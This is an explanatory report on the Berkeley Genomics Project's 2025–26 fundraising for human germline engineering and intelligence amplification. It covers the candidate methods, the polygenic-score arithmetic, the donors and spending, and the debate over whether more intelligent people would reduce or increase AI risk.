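# The Berkeley Genomics Project's 2025 fundraising for human intelligence amplification

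## What is the Berkeley Genomics Project, and what technology does it want?

The Berkeley Genomics Project (BGP) is a two-person organisation that tries to speed up genetic technology for choosing or changing the DNA of future children. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Rachel Reid founded it. Benson-Tilsen is a mathematician who used to work on AI alignment (making advanced AI systems do what people want). He wants parents to be able to have much more intelligent children, chiefly because he thinks such people could reduce the danger from AI. In 2025 he asked the public to fund the work, and by early January 2026 he had raised about $106,500 through the crowdfunding site Manifund.

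Benson-Tilsen earned a mathematics degree at the University of Chicago and then joined the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies how to keep advanced AI safe. His staff biography, The Org's *Tsvi Benson-Tilsen*, lists abstract subjects such as logical uncertainty and the foundations of rational agency. After seven years he concluded that he was not clever enough to solve the alignment problem, and according to a press profile excerpted in the Genetic Literacy Project's *Singularity crisis ahead?* he does not think anyone else is either. That conclusion led to BGP. His funding proposal, Manifund's *accelerating strong human germline genomic engineering to make lots of geniuses*, gives the final aim as lowering existential risk, the risk that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses its future. The threat he has in mind is artificial general intelligence (AGI), by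 which he means AI that surpasses humans in every way, including scientific creativity.

Benson-Tilsen writes for BGP, Reid concentrates on events, and the two connect scientists, founders and funders. BGP does no laboratory work, though *A basic case for donating to the Berkeley Genomics Project* lists a laboratory project among possible future goals. In the same piece, Benson-Tilsen tells donors that neither of them trained as a biologist or geneticist.

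He calls the field reprogenetics, meaning genetic and reproductive technology that lets parents make genomic choices for their future children. The part he most wants is germline engineering, which means choosing or changing the DNA of the egg, sperm or embryo from which a child grows, so that every cell in the child carries that DNA. Human intelligence amplification is a wider term for any method of making people more intelligent, and a "strong" method is one with a large effect. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, from January 2026, he asks readers to imagine a gain of 30 or 50 IQ points, enough to turn an average person into a genius. One standard deviation (SD), the usual unit of spread, is 15 points on an IQ test, so these gains are 2 and about 3.3 SDs. He uses IQ because psychologists can measure it fairly easily, but he grants that it misses much of what he cares about, such as wisdom and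 creativity.

### From a score to a child

Benson-Tilsen's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024) splits the technical work into four tasks. Scientists must know which genomes tend to produce very intelligent people, make a cell with such a genome, know what epigenetic state a healthy embryo needs, and put the cell into that state. A pregnancy and a childhood then follow.

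The first task depends on polygenic scores. Researchers compare many people's DNA with their test results, estimate the effect of each genetic variant, and add up the effects to make one prediction. Almost no variant changes IQ by even half a point. Benson-Tilsen thinks this task is already solved well enough.

His book-length *Methods for strong human germline engineering* (March 2025) describes several candidate methods for the second task.

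Editing changes the DNA directly, with molecular tools such as CRISPR. A laboratory would edit a line of stem cells in rounds and screen out damaged cells as it went. At 20 edits a round and a couple of weeks per round, several hundred edits would take more than half a year. Editing is the most mature of the methods. In June, Tangermann (2026) reported in *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"* that scientists had edited human embryos at the single-cell stage, though making hundreds of edits in one genome would be harder.

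Repeated selection works with DNA that people already carry. It relies on meiosis, the cell division that shuffles a person's paired chromosomes and gives each egg or sperm half of the result. A laboratory would put cells through meiosis, keep those with the best scores, combine them into new full cells and repeat the process. Benson-Tilsen estimates that this would raise the score by more than 10 SDs, for very roughly $100,000 and a few months' work, if someone learns to induce meiosis so that the resulting cells keep growing in culture.

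Chromosome selection leaves out the repeated shuffling. A laboratory would find the best copy of each chromosome among several cells and combine those copies in one cell. He calculates that using a single couple's embryos would raise the score by over 6 standard deviations. The method is mechanically difficult because chromosomes are tiny and break easily, and nobody has yet assembled a human genome this way.

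Even if one of these methods works, the resulting cell may be unable to grow into a healthy baby because it lacks the right epigenetic marks. These are chemical tags on the DNA and the proteins around it that affect which genes a cell uses. Egg and sperm carry different sets of marks, and an embryo needs both. When Benson-Tilsen wrote the book, no laboratory had fully established either set in human cells in a dish. He calls this the main bottleneck because any of several methods might produce the desired genome, but almost every strong method would still require solving this problem.

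Cloning illustrates the risks. Dolly the sheep was the only lamb born from 277 attempts with adult udder cells. The book cites a study in which 42% of cloned calves died within 150 days of delivery. Benson-Tilsen worries most about marks that are good enough for a live birth but not for a healthy child. Chromosome selection appeals to him partly because it might avoid this problem. If technicians could move chromosomes from natural sperm, eggs or embryos quickly, without weeks of cell culture, the natural marks might survive.

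Companies today instead sell embryo selection, in which parents make several embryos by in vitro fertilisation, a company reads the DNA of a few cells from each, and the parents transfer the embryo whose scores they like best. The embryos have natural epigenetic marks, which avoids the bottleneck, but the gain is small. A couple has few embryos to choose from, and those embryos have about half the genetic variance of the population. Benson-Tilsen calculates that choosing the best of 100 embryos, using a score that correlates at 0.4 with IQ, would gain about 10 IQ points, and that choosing from a million would add only 10 more.

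Companies were still selling the service in 2026 and advertising it for intelligence. In June, *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?* (Fechtel, 2026) criticised startups such as Herasight for pressing parents to make their children compete from the first moments of life. In November, *A Peter Thiel-backed startup says its AI can find a 14-point IQ…* (Komando, 2026) reported that Nucleus Genomics advertises that it can detect differences of 14 IQ points among one couple's embryos, and that fertility doctors and geneticists were urging people to slow down. On the assumptions in Benson-Tilsen's book, the highest and lowest predictions among a dozen embryos would typically differ by about 14 points, but parents who chose the embryo with the highest prediction could expect only about 7 points more than from one picked at random.

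### The 50-point estimate

The case for something stronger rests on a calculation in the 2024 post. If a score has a correlation *r* with IQ, people *z* SDs above average on the score will average *r* × *z* SDs above the mean in IQ. Benson-Tilsen cites a score that explains just over 12% of the variance in IQ. The correlation is the square root of that share, about 0.35, which he rounds down to one third. Ten SDs of selection on the score then give about 3.3 SDs of IQ, or 50 points.

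The goal in the same post is far higher. He wants many people who are 7 SDs (105 points) above the mean, a level he puts at one person in a trillion. At a correlation of one third, an *expected* gain of that size would need 21 SDs of selection. With less selection, a few children would still reach that level by chance. The score leaves some 89% of the variance unexplained, so children with a score 10 SDs above the mean would vary around an IQ of 150 with an SD of about 14 points, and on a normal curve roughly one in 20,000 of them would exceed 205. Better scores or exceptionally able parents would improve those odds. Still, the 30 to 50 points of January 2026 are much closer than 7 SDs to what the calculation supports.

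The calculation assumes that the variants cause the whole correlation, which is doubtful. Parents pass on a home as well as genes, and groups with different ancestry often live in different circumstances, so a score can predict IQ across a population partly by picking up these differences. Comparing siblings is a stricter test because they share a home and ancestry. Saskia Selzam and colleagues did this in *Comparing Within- and Between-Family Polygenic Score Prediction* (2019), using up to 2,366 pairs of non-identical twins. For intelligence and school achievement, prediction was on average 60% stronger between families than within them, and much of the difference disappeared once they controlled for the families' social and economic position. Applying that ratio in full to the estimate above would cut the correlation from 0.33 to about 0.21 and the gain from 50 points to 31.

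Benson-Tilsen allows for such a correction in *Methods for strong human germline engineering*, where he says that he has not evaluated the literature on IQ scores and that his figures should shrink in proportion if the causal correlation is below the 0.4 he assumes. He does not account for scores working less well in ancestry groups other than the one that supplied the data. Editing has the additional problem that an editor has to pick the causal variant, and researchers currently often cannot tell which of about five neighbouring variants that is. Selection avoids this problem because it moves long stretches of DNA, which carry the causal variant along with its neighbours.

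With a correlation of 0.2, the plan would be less effective but could still work. Extrapolation is a harder problem. Nobody has ever had a score 10 SDs above average, so there are no data on whether the effects still add up that far from the average. The book's calculations all use linear scores, which ignore interactions between genes. Rafe Kennedy, a donor, raised this problem in his comment on Manifund. He thought the predictors and the assumption of linearity would probably fail if pushed too far, at the risk of harming a child.

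Benson-Tilsen has offered two answers to worries of this kind. The first is a toy model with invented numbers. In it, IQ is the number of heads in 10,000 coin flips, so one SD is 50 heads, and scientists know 1,000 of the coins. Turning 150 known coins from tails to heads adds 3 SDs, and there are an enormous number of ways to choose the 150, so a large gain need not depend on one particular set of variants. However, the model assumes that the coins' effects add up, which is the point in dispute. His second answer is that a child produced by selection has an entirely natural genome and should resemble living people with the same score, so researchers can study the people at the top of the scale. This reply is good but limited. He concedes that it becomes difficult beyond about 3 SDs, and at a correlation of one third, 3 SDs on the score correspond to only 15 IQ points.

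He accepts that IQ can't safely be raised without limit. The book warns that pushing it too high would cause severe physiological problems, and that nobody knows where the limit is. The 2024 post discusses an evolutionary version of this worry, called "Algernon's law": if evolution could have made brains smarter through some change but didn't, that change probably had a drawback. Benson-Tilsen answers that deliberate selection can remove more harmful mutations than natural selection does, and that some drawbacks that mattered in the past, such as a brain that uses more energy, hardly matter to people with plenty to eat.

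The variants may also affect traits other than intelligence. Many scores are based partly on years of schooling, which are easier to record than IQ but depend on temperament as well as ability. A parent who selected on such a score would therefore also select for some of that temperament. Benson-Tilsen raises this concern, along with the possibility that traits nobody can score, such as wisdom or kindness, would decline unnoticed, but he expects the effects to be small. Known correlations between IQ and personality traits are mostly below 0.3 or even 0.2. At a correlation of 0.25, a gain of 4 SDs in IQ would shift a trait by 1 SD, to a level that about one person in six already exceeds. This is reassuring about selection for IQ itself, but less so about selection on a score based on schooling, which may be more strongly linked to personality than IQ is.

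### Why not implants, adult editing or emulation?

Benson-Tilsen prefers the germline route because it copies what already exists in nature. Billions of living people provide evidence of which genomes are associated with high ability, and scientists can use that evidence to breed cells without understanding how the brain produces thought. Most of the alternatives require that understanding.

He writes in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* that current brain implants, for example, provide fewer than 10,000 connections, while a major effect on problem-solving would probably need more than a million, and that current electrodes kill more neurons than they record. It is also unclear what the added connections should do. Editing the brain cells of adults would use the same genetic knowledge as germline engineering, but the editing molecules have to reach enormous numbers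 of cells, they damage DNA, and many of the relevant genes have already had their effect by adulthood. His optimistic upper estimate for adult editing is 2 or 3 SDs. That is not far below his germline estimate of 3.3 SDs, so much of his preference for germline engineering must come from thinking it more likely to work at all.

He objects to brain emulation, the simulation of a scanned brain on a computer, mainly because he considers it dangerous. A partial success could give AI developers a major advance, and the simulated mind might drift away from human values. He maintained these judgements in *SFF's HSEE grant round; human intelligence amplification projects I'd like to see* (2026), written for people seeking grants from the philanthropic Survival and Flourishing Fund. There he also acknowledged two drawbacks of reprogenetics, his preferred approach. It can benefit only people who are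 not yet born, and it is harder to improve by trial and error than an engineered device.

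## How much money was sought and raised, who gave it, and what did it pay for?

When Benson-Tilsen posted his proposal on Manifund in March 2025, he was living on his savings and had no other funding for the project. He asked for up to two years' salary, plus money for research contractors and events, but the text on Manifund gives no dollar amounts. He wrote that minimal funding would keep him in an apartment for another month, and that full funding would let him stop fundraising, concentrate on the work and hire more help. Manifund's *Science & technology* listing from June 2025 shows $17.9K raised but no goal, so the minimum and the target remain unclear.

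Benson-Tilsen, posting as TsviBT, announced the campaign as a drive of forty days and forty nights on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. Judging by Manifund's *human intelligence amplification berkeley genomics project*, a copy of the proposal page from early April, Austin Chen approved the project for Manifund in the middle of March because it fitted Manifund's charitable mission of furthering public scientific research. Chen also said that the agenda seemed intriguing and that Benson-Tilsen had a track record in the rationalist community, a loose network of people interested in reasoning and in the dangers of AI. He did not assess whether the technology would work. Benson-Tilsen told donors that he had no track record on similar projects.

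In early January 2026, Benson-Tilsen's Manifund profile listed 24 donations totaling $106,502. It showed how many days or months ago each one arrived, so the periods in this table are approximate.

| Period | Donations | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| March and April 2025 | 14 | $17,610 |
| May to August 2025 | 4 | $375 |
| September 2025 | 2 | $10,027 |
| Around the start of December 2025 | 1 | $75,000 |
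| Rest of December 2025 | 3 | $3,490 |

The forty-day drive brought in nearly all of the first $18,000, and then donations almost stopped. Around August, Benson-Tilsen withdrew $8,984, which emptied the account. On 15 September he posted a progress update, and a donor who had already given $5,000 gave another $10,000. A single gift of $75,000 followed, and in early January, after three withdrawals totalling $26,985, the account held $79,517.

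The total on the Manifund profile does not include gifts made to BGP through Hack Club, a non-profit that also holds money for other organisations. Donors could give this way if they did not want to appear on Manifund.

### Who gave, and why

One donation supplied 70% of the money. Neither the profile nor the comments on the proposal identify the donor, and Benson-Tilsen thanked "very generous donors" in the December appeal without naming them. Outsiders so cannot tell why the donor gave, how closely the donor examined the plan, or whether the donor is connected to BGP or to a company in the field.

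The next largest donor was Rahul Swaminathan, who gave $15,000 in two gifts. His profile says that he looks for high-impact projects that bigger funders mostly won't support, and BGP is the only project he has given to on Manifund. With his first gift, he wrote that this was an obvious thing to try and that a plausible alternative might make people more willing to pause AI development. He added that he didn't know how realistic the plan was, but he was encouraging someone whose writing he found well thought out.

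Rafe Kennedy gave $7,000 in about April 2025 and explained why. He expects very intelligent people to reduce existential risk a great deal if they grow up in time. He had spent a fair amount of time on the question and found that much of the writing that best answered his concerns was by Benson-Tilsen. He was unsure about the ethics of choosing a future child's traits, and he liked that Benson-Tilsen was writing so much about it. He also thought the team was unusually likely to stop if it found good enough arguments that the work was immoral or wouldn't succeed. But he was "deferring fairly hard" to Benson-Tilsen on the technology and had not spent much time looking for faults in the technical case. He considered giving more but wanted to keep some money for other ways of reducing existential risk.

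These three donors gave $97,000, or 91% of the total. The other 20 donations came to $9,502, and more than half were for $100 or less. Mati Roy called his contribution very small but symbolic, and the work solid and very neglected. Dusan Nesic, who knew Benson-Tilsen personally, vouched for his integrity. Nesic also said he wanted his own children to be as clever as he could make them, and told Benson-Tilsen to hurry up. A few other donors left brief encouragement.

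These comments show that Benson-Tilsen could persuade people who knew him or had read his work closely, but they are weak evidence about the biology. Swaminathan and Kennedy, the two largest donors to give reasons publicly, both said they had not decided whether the plan was technically sound, and Chen's approval did not depend on whether it was.

### What BGP did in its first year

By the time of the proposal, BGP had hosted three talks by experts on germline engineering. In April it held a small conference with six speakers on genomics and reproduction. Its main event was the Reproductive Frontiers Summit in June 2025, which drew over 100 scientists, entrepreneurs, parents and enthusiasts. BGP then began publishing recordings of the talks. It also published articles, including a visual roadmap to germline engineering and a statement of the future it hopes reprogenetics will bring. Benson-Tilsen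 researched chromosome selection, and he also lists "behind-the-scenes support" for the field, such as connecting people and helping them find funding.

Manifund donors paid for only part of this. *Methods for strong human germline engineering*, the most substantial piece of writing BGP counts among its output, appeared on 3 March 2025, before the first donation. Only one withdrawal, of $9,001, came before the summit. The September update lists activities but no costs, so it is unclear how much of the $26,985 withdrawn by January paid for Benson-Tilsen's living expenses and how much for contractors or events. The sum is small for ten months of work by two people, and Reid seems to have worked without pay. Benson-Tilsen's December appeal lists "Pay Rachel anything ever?" among the possible uses of further donations.

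It is harder to judge what the work achieved. BGP exists to make a technology arrive sooner, and its proposed method was to attract money, talent and political support to the remaining scientific problems. Attendance figures and articles are evidence that BGP was active and could gather an audience, but not that any laboratory started a project, or any funder paid for one, because of BGP. The support behind the scenes is the activity most likely to have had such an effect, but Benson-Tilsen gives no examples of it in his updates. A year is also a short time for such results to appear.

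### The December appeal

On 18 December 2025 Benson-Tilsen published *A basic case for donating to the Berkeley Genomics Project* on the Effective Altruism Forum and on LessWrong, a related forum about reasoning and AI risk. He told readers that BGP had met the minimum it needed to continue. The $75,000 had arrived by then, and the account held at least $76,000. The appeal seems to have raised little. By early January it had brought in at most $3,490 through Manifund, assuming it prompted all three donations that followed the $75,000.

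BGP was therefore asking for money to expand. Benson-Tilsen wanted to pay someone to run the next summit, since organising it took time away from research and writing. He also wanted money for a video editor, more events and a somewhat longer period of financial security for himself. Academic consultants would draft safety standards for particular technologies, write articles and apply for grants. One grant might fund an independent body to check the polygenic scores that companies sell, since parents have few ways to check the predictions themselves. Another might fund a biobank, a collection of DNA samples and health records, for populations that existing research has neglected, because the scores work less well for some ancestry groups.

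The longer list of possible future goals included an open letter on reprogenetics, a job board for the field, a bigger effort to reach the media, and a first-person account by a woman using today's methods to have more intelligent children. Benson-Tilsen described all these plans as current guesses about what might help.

Benson-Tilsen argued that people should give to BGP in particular because it works where few others do. Large research fields already study DNA sequencing, gene editing and reproduction, and several companies work on embryo selection or on making eggs and sperm in the laboratory. BGP cannot speed those up and does not plan to. Benson-Tilsen wants to work on the technologies that would come next, which he thinks people neglect because they are speculative and difficult, academics avoid needless controversy, and funders restrict research on human embryos. This is a reasonable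 case that a small organisation could do something useful, though the same obstacles would also slow BGP down. He admitted that it was hard to say how much progress anyone could make.

He also acknowledged that BGP is a tiny and largely unproven team whose founders lack training in biology. That gap matters less for running a summit than for deciding which laboratory problems to fund, and consultants could supply some of the missing expertise. He warned that journalists might write unflattering articles about BGP and its public donors. He suggested that anyone thinking of giving more than $20,000 also consider scientific research, either as a philanthropist or as an investor.

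The most serious weakness he named was regulation, which he wrote blocks the field to a significant extent and which BGP was neither able nor planning to do much about directly. This was less ambitious than the March proposal, in which he planned to work with scientists, the public and policymakers to create ethical guidelines and legal regulation favourable to innovation. BGP did make one direct attempt in May 2025, when *Policy recommendations regarding reproductive technology* (TsviBT, 2025) listed six policies the United States could adopt to speed up new reproductive technologies, such as artificial wombs and lab-made eggs and sperm. By December he was relying on indirect influence, and hoped that better public communication and gradual technical progress would change the rules.

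Benson-Tilsen had withdrawn an average of about $2,700 a month since the campaign began. At that rate, BGP's balance in early January would last almost two and a half years, longer than the two years of salary he had first asked for. Hiring staff or paying Reid would use it up much faster. Donors who gave after December were therefore paying mainly for additional work, and the value of their gifts depends on how useful that work would be.

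### Funding and activities in 2026

BGP continued its programme in 2026. *Attend the 2026 Reproductive Frontiers Summit, June 16–18, Berkeley* advertised experts on polygenic prediction, embryo editing, artificial wombs, and the ethics and regulation of reproductive technology. In a spring update on Manifund, Benson-Tilsen called the summit an annual event and linked to a report on chromosome selection, the first of three he expected. He had promised donors white papers on the subject a little over half a year earlier, in September 2025.

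The organisation may also have changed its name, but the evidence is indirect. *Berkeley Genomics aims to fund projects accelerating strong reprogenetics*, an automated summary on the news aggregator PulseAugur, attributes a list of research projects to Berkeley Genomics. The list appears to be Benson-Tilsen's *Projects that might help accelerate strong reprogenetics*, in which he offers to help direct funding to scientists. He has since linked to an article with the same title on the website of a Reprogenetics Institute, which could be BGP under a new name, a successor or a separate body.

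Much larger sums became available to the field that summer. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) opened a grant round for "human self-enhancement and empowerment", with a planned budget of $2–4 million from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. It was one of three themed rounds in 2026; the others covered climate change and animal welfare. SFF hoped these rounds would reach causes it might not have funded before. The organisers' reasoning resembles Benson-Tilsen's. They fear that AI could replace humanity, and they think more intelligent people would have a better chance of keeping pace with it. They invited technical research and philosophical work on how people should use enhancement technologies.

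SFF made Benson-Tilsen one of the round's recommenders, who evaluate applications with the funder and agree on which projects to support and how much to give each. In *SFF’s HSEE grant round; human intelligence amplification projects I’d like to see* he stressed that he did not have the final say. He told applicants that his bar would probably be high and he was unlikely to recommend a project without first speaking to the applicant. His ideal proposal would explain how a technology could make people much more intelligent, set out a detailed route to it, identify the main obstacles and tackle them. He conceded that this standard was unrealistic and that a good project might do only one of these things. He was also open to work on ethics, governance, advocacy and fundraising, which is close to what BGP does.

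Applications closed on 8 July, and SFF expected to announce its recommendations by the end of November 2026. It is unclear whether BGP applied or received anything, so the $2–4 million does not count as money raised for BGP.

In the original proposal, in March 2025, Benson-Tilsen warned that there might not be much philanthropic money for BGP to attract to the field, or that BGP might be unable to reach it. A year later, Tallinn had set aside roughly 20 to 40 times what BGP had raised on Manifund for a round covering a field that includes reprogenetics, and Benson-Tilsen was helping to decide where the money should go. If his advice improved the use of even a twentieth of the lower amount, it would have affected about as much money as his own campaign raised. It is unknown whether BGP's work influenced Tallinn's decision or SFF's choice of Benson-Tilsen.

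Benson-Tilsen has since taken on another role at SFF, as a speculation grantor, and can approve requests himself. He has named reprogenetics as a particular interest. Speculation grants are quicker awards, which most recipients get within a month of approval. Applicants also need one to be sure that a later grant round will consider them, and more than 95% of the applications that SFF evaluated in past rounds had received one.

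## Would more intelligent people make AI less dangerous, or more?

On Manifund, Benson-Tilsen's case to donors had four premises:

1. Alignment is probably too difficult for people now alive.
2. The only hope is therefore to delay AGI, at least until people can solve alignment.
3. More intelligent people could solve alignment, or could help humanity do without AGI.
4. Germline engineering is the only strong way of producing such people that is likely to work and likely to be feasible soon.

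Donors don't need to accept all of these premises. The first rests on researchers' judgement, and Benson-Tilsen formed his as an alignment researcher. In *New cause area* (TsviBT, 2026), he adds that more money for alignment would hardly help at the moment, and he believes a significant part of the field agrees. A more hopeful donor might still pay for abler researchers as insurance. The second premise is stronger than the plan requires. The children have to grow up before AGI arrives, but the delay could come either from governments holding AGI back or from AGI being hard to build. Germline engineering has to work, though other methods may work too. A donor who cares only about preventing disease could ignore AI altogether, and Benson-Tilsen thinks the technology would be worth having for that reason.

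Donors who want to reduce the danger from AI do need the third premise, and in a stronger form. More intelligent people could solve alignment, but they could also build AGI, so these donors have to believe that such people would, on balance, lower the risk.

Benson-Tilsen had always taken for granted that more intelligent people would make AI less dangerous. He defended this view in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (November 2025; HIA is his abbreviation for human intelligence amplification) after several people asked whether more clever people would simply mean more people building AGI. He wrote the essay under heavy time pressure and intends to publish a fuller version. In January 2026 he collected the arguments against his view in *HIA and X-risk part 2*.

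### Why he expects intelligence to help

One of his reasons is that he defers to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whom he considers the best thinker on reducing the risk from AGI. Yudkowsky regards amplification as a main way to escape that risk, provided the world first delays AGI. His main hope is that very intelligent people would solve alignment.

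The website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* supports the same idea. The site's *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem* describes humans as "pre-aligned", in that they share basic motives and other people have some chance of telling who is kind. It suggests that people one or two steps beyond Einstein might be able to solve alignment on the first try. The book's online supplement, *Why would making humans smarter help?*, is more cautious. It calls amplification a promising option that deserves more investment but is very uncertain to succeed, and recommends it as one of several paths to pursue after a shutdown of AI development.

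This support shows that some people who are very worried about AI take the idea seriously, but it adds little independent evidence. Benson-Tilsen spent years at the institute Yudkowsky co-founded, he wrote four of the ten works on the website's reading list, and the website's writers say they aren't experts in the biotechnology.

Benson-Tilsen's shortest argument is the reversal test, which he takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He thinks making people less intelligent would not reduce the risk from AI, and he finds it implausible that the present level of intelligence is the safest. He concludes that raising it would probably reduce the risk, though he adds that this isn't really a proof.

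The first step is weaker than it looks. Benson-Tilsen assumes in part 2 that AGI will kill everyone unless someone has solved alignment, that alignment is extremely hard, and that any research bringing AGI closer is bad. If he is right, a less inventive humanity might take much longer to build AGI and be safer from it. He also offers an answer to the second step. Institutions have adapted to people as they are, so a rapid change could weaken society's control over dangerous technology. The present level of intelligence might then be the safest because institutions are adapted to it, rather than by coincidence.

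A more substantial argument is that good outcomes need more ideas than bad ones. Anyone with a knife can cut into a patient, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do afterwards. It is easier to make nuclear material melt down than to draw usable power from it. Benson-Tilsen thinks that making a beneficial AGI is much harder than making a lethal one. The careful builder also gets only one attempt, because a mistake would kill everyone, while a reckless builder can fail many times and learn from each failure. Careful builders must therefore think the problem through in advance, so he expects extra intelligence to help good projects more than bad ones.

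These analogies make it plausible that safe AGI requires more knowledge than unsafe AGI, but they don't show which would come first. If unsafe AGI needs fewer ideas, a larger supply of ideas could help people finish it sooner, before safe AGI is ready. Governments, for example, had nuclear bombs before they had nuclear power stations. The argument is much stronger if something holds back the builders of unsafe AGI in the meantime, which is the second premise.

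Benson-Tilsen also expects abundance to weaken the motive for building AGI. If millions of geniuses were already curing cancer and slowing ageing, there would be less reason to gamble on a machine that might do the same. A richer society could spend more on monitoring AI research and treat its clever children better. He suspects that some AGI researchers chose the work partly because of bad experiences at school, and says the share could be 4% or 40%. To support his wider claim about abundance, he cites the long trend towards better health, more leisure and less war, which he thinks wealth may have caused. But that wealth also paid for nuclear weapons and the companies now trying to build AGI.

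David T, a commenter on *New cause area*, doubted that a shortage of clever people motivates AI developers. He thinks they are building AGI because they believe they can, and because they expect it to be cheaper, easier to control and better at solving problems than any human. Benson-Tilsen replied that he wasn't confident either way, but that the promise of cures matters in politics. When someone proposes a global ban, others object that AI could cure cancer, and he wants to be able to answer that people could get the cures without the danger. This narrower claim is easier to defend because it concerns public support for a ban and doesn't require any developer to lose interest. That support may also be the one benefit that could begin before the children grow up, if people found the prospect of cures convincing enough.

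His last main reason is that more intelligent researchers would see the danger. Most leaders of AI research don't want to die, so he thinks they would stop if they understood what AGI would do. He compares researchers who understood this to people who know about exponential growth and so are afraid as soon as they see the first thousand cases of a pandemic. He concedes that clever people can deceive themselves, but he thinks this becomes harder as a danger becomes more concrete, and that understanding a danger makes it more concrete. He also expects social pressure to help. AI researchers can now dismiss critics as less able or less informed, but this would be difficult if many obviously abler people were saying that nobody should build AGI.

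### What very intelligent people do now

This last argument is easier to check than the others because very intelligent people already exist. A commenter on part 2, assuming an IQ of 145 for the sake of argument, estimated that about 11 million people score higher. The commenter wrote that almost none of them are trying to do anything about the risk from AI, and gave the mathematician Terence Tao as an example. Ten years ago they might never have thought about AI, but that no longer explains their inaction. The commenter therefore concluded that strategic competence, the ability to recognise which problems matter and respond sensibly, has surprisingly little to do with intelligence. If so, amplification might create harder strategic problems without making people better at handling them.

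The 11 million figure assumes a worldwide average IQ of 100. Another comment argued that this norm comes from rich, healthy countries. With an average of 90, the number falls to about one million, but the original objection still holds.

A commenter on Wei Dai's *Relitigating the race to build friendly AI* (2025) went further, and called the comment about three-quarters honest opinion and one quarter devil's advocacy. The commenter thought existing geniuses had done more to advance dangerous AI than safe AI. By default, more geniuses would speed up all intellectual work and bring humanity to the same outcome sooner, "probably doom". Among people the commenter had observed, raw intelligence and good judgement about AI seemed roughly unrelated. This didn't fit the more hopeful possibility that the dangerous people are those clever enough to build AGI but not clever enough to see why they shouldn't,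 and that amplified people would be beyond that range. The commenter also thought a few thousand geniuses wouldn't improve the decisions of presidents and chief executives, since millions of people are already more intelligent than some of those in charge.

These comments are closer to evidence than the pandemic comparison, but they are impressions. Few people at any level of intelligence work on AI risk, so the small number of geniuses who do is weak evidence about whether concern rises with intelligence. A useful test would compare the number of people making AI safer with the number making it more powerful at each level of intelligence, but nobody in these discussions offers such figures.

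Benson-Tilsen's guess is that strategic competence requires high intelligence combined with other traits that nobody has identified. He thinks the same is true of the ability to solve deep philosophical problems and to organise large groups. In his view, more IQ would still help people who have the other traits a lot, but it is a poor substitute for those traits and works as one only if people also encounter the right ideas. He concludes that amplification would still be very valuable, but so would good parenting and a culture in which these children could learn to think well. This is a considerable concession, because it means that many amplified people could be as uninterested in AI risk as today's geniuses are, and that the benefit depends partly on things BGP's technology wouldn't provide.

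Rafe Kennedy had raised a version of this problem on Manifund when he donated. He thinks that above some level of intelligence people would realise by themselves that humans could lose control of AI, but he doesn't know what that level is. He considers John von Neumann, the mathematician who helped design the atomic bomb and early computers, more intelligent than the founders of the AI risk field, yet fears he might have worked on making AI more powerful. Kennedy expects most supporters of germline engineering to aim no higher than slightly above the most intelligent people who have ever lived. He approves of that limit for the children's sake, but it might produce people like von Neumann who don't see the danger. He noted that this is less of a concern because they would only have to judge existing arguments correctly, not discover the problem themselves. If the plan works and there is enough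 time, he still expects it to cut existential risk by about half.

In part 2, Benson-Tilsen illustrates the worry about wisdom with a three-year-old who suddenly gains an adult's strength. The child would do little damage if they also gained an adult's self-control, but would be a disaster without it. Selection for IQ might similarly make people more capable without making them wiser. Another commenter thought this was the strongest argument against amplification, because developers would select for what tests can measure.

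In November he had answered that judgement and wisdom are difficult mental tasks, which more intelligence should help with. He says much the same about several other objections. For example, if society draws clever people into building AGI, then fixing society is a hard problem that may need more brainpower too. He also doubts that some critics sincerely believe society turns intelligence to bad ends, because most of them aren't working to fix that. But their choice of work doesn't affect whether they are right. And extra brainpower may not go to the problems that need it, as AI alignment already shows.

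Parents could in principle select for character as well. Riccardo Zucco, commenting on *New cause area*, feared "unaligned" superintelligent humans and suggested subsidising intelligence gains only if they came with a voluntary moral upgrade. Kennedy wanted at least to check that a child wouldn't be unusually cruel or domineering, but he understood that predictors of personality are poor. The commenter under Wei Dai's post added in December 2025 that better predictors wouldn't solve the problem, because there is no reason to expect parents to favour truth-seeking children who would help with AI risk. Benson-Tilsen assumes that the technology would be open to everyone, partly because he considers restricted access ethically fraught and largely unworkable, so he can't avoid this problem by choosing who gets it.

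Tyler Kolota worried that genes for intelligence would also make people less sociable and more prone to mental disorders. Benson-Tilsen cited a genetic study of 269,867 people in which intelligence had negative genetic correlations with depressive symptoms (−0.27), schizophrenia (−0.21) and attention deficit disorder (−0.36), and a positive one with autism (0.25). These results are reassuring about most of those conditions, but the study didn't measure wisdom or concern for humanity's future.

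The economist Garett Jones argues in *Hive Mind* that IQ predicts a country's success much better than a person's, according to Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2015). *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* attributes the difference to the benefits people get from having intelligent neighbours. If that is right, amplification could make societies richer and perhaps better governed. But good schools and nutrition raise both IQ and incomes, so the correlation doesn't show how much of a country's success is caused by intelligence. It also concerns national averages, which a small number of geniuses would barely change. And a more successful country may also be better at building AGI.

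### Red and Blue research

Benson-Tilsen's own counterargument in part 2 is mostly about relative speed. If greater intelligence speeds up everything, the outcome depends on what it speeds up most. He places research that brings AGI closer on a rough spectrum from "Red" to "Blue". Red research scales up ideas that already work, with large training runs, a lot of money and public attention. Blue research looks for the new ideas that later systems will depend on. At any given moment, Red research is more likely to set off a runaway increase in AI capability, but Blue research does more to bring AGI closer in the long run.

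Very intelligent people would probably speed up Blue research most directly, because it depends more on difficult ideas than on money. It is also hard to regulate, because inspectors can detect a large data centre by its chips and energy use, but a few theorists can work on ordinary computers. Red research would gain less from their ideas and more from recruiting them, since it offers money and status. People have kept joining it despite public warnings about AI, and Benson-Tilsen takes this as a sign that amplified children might do the same. AI companies might also hurry to finish before those children grew up.

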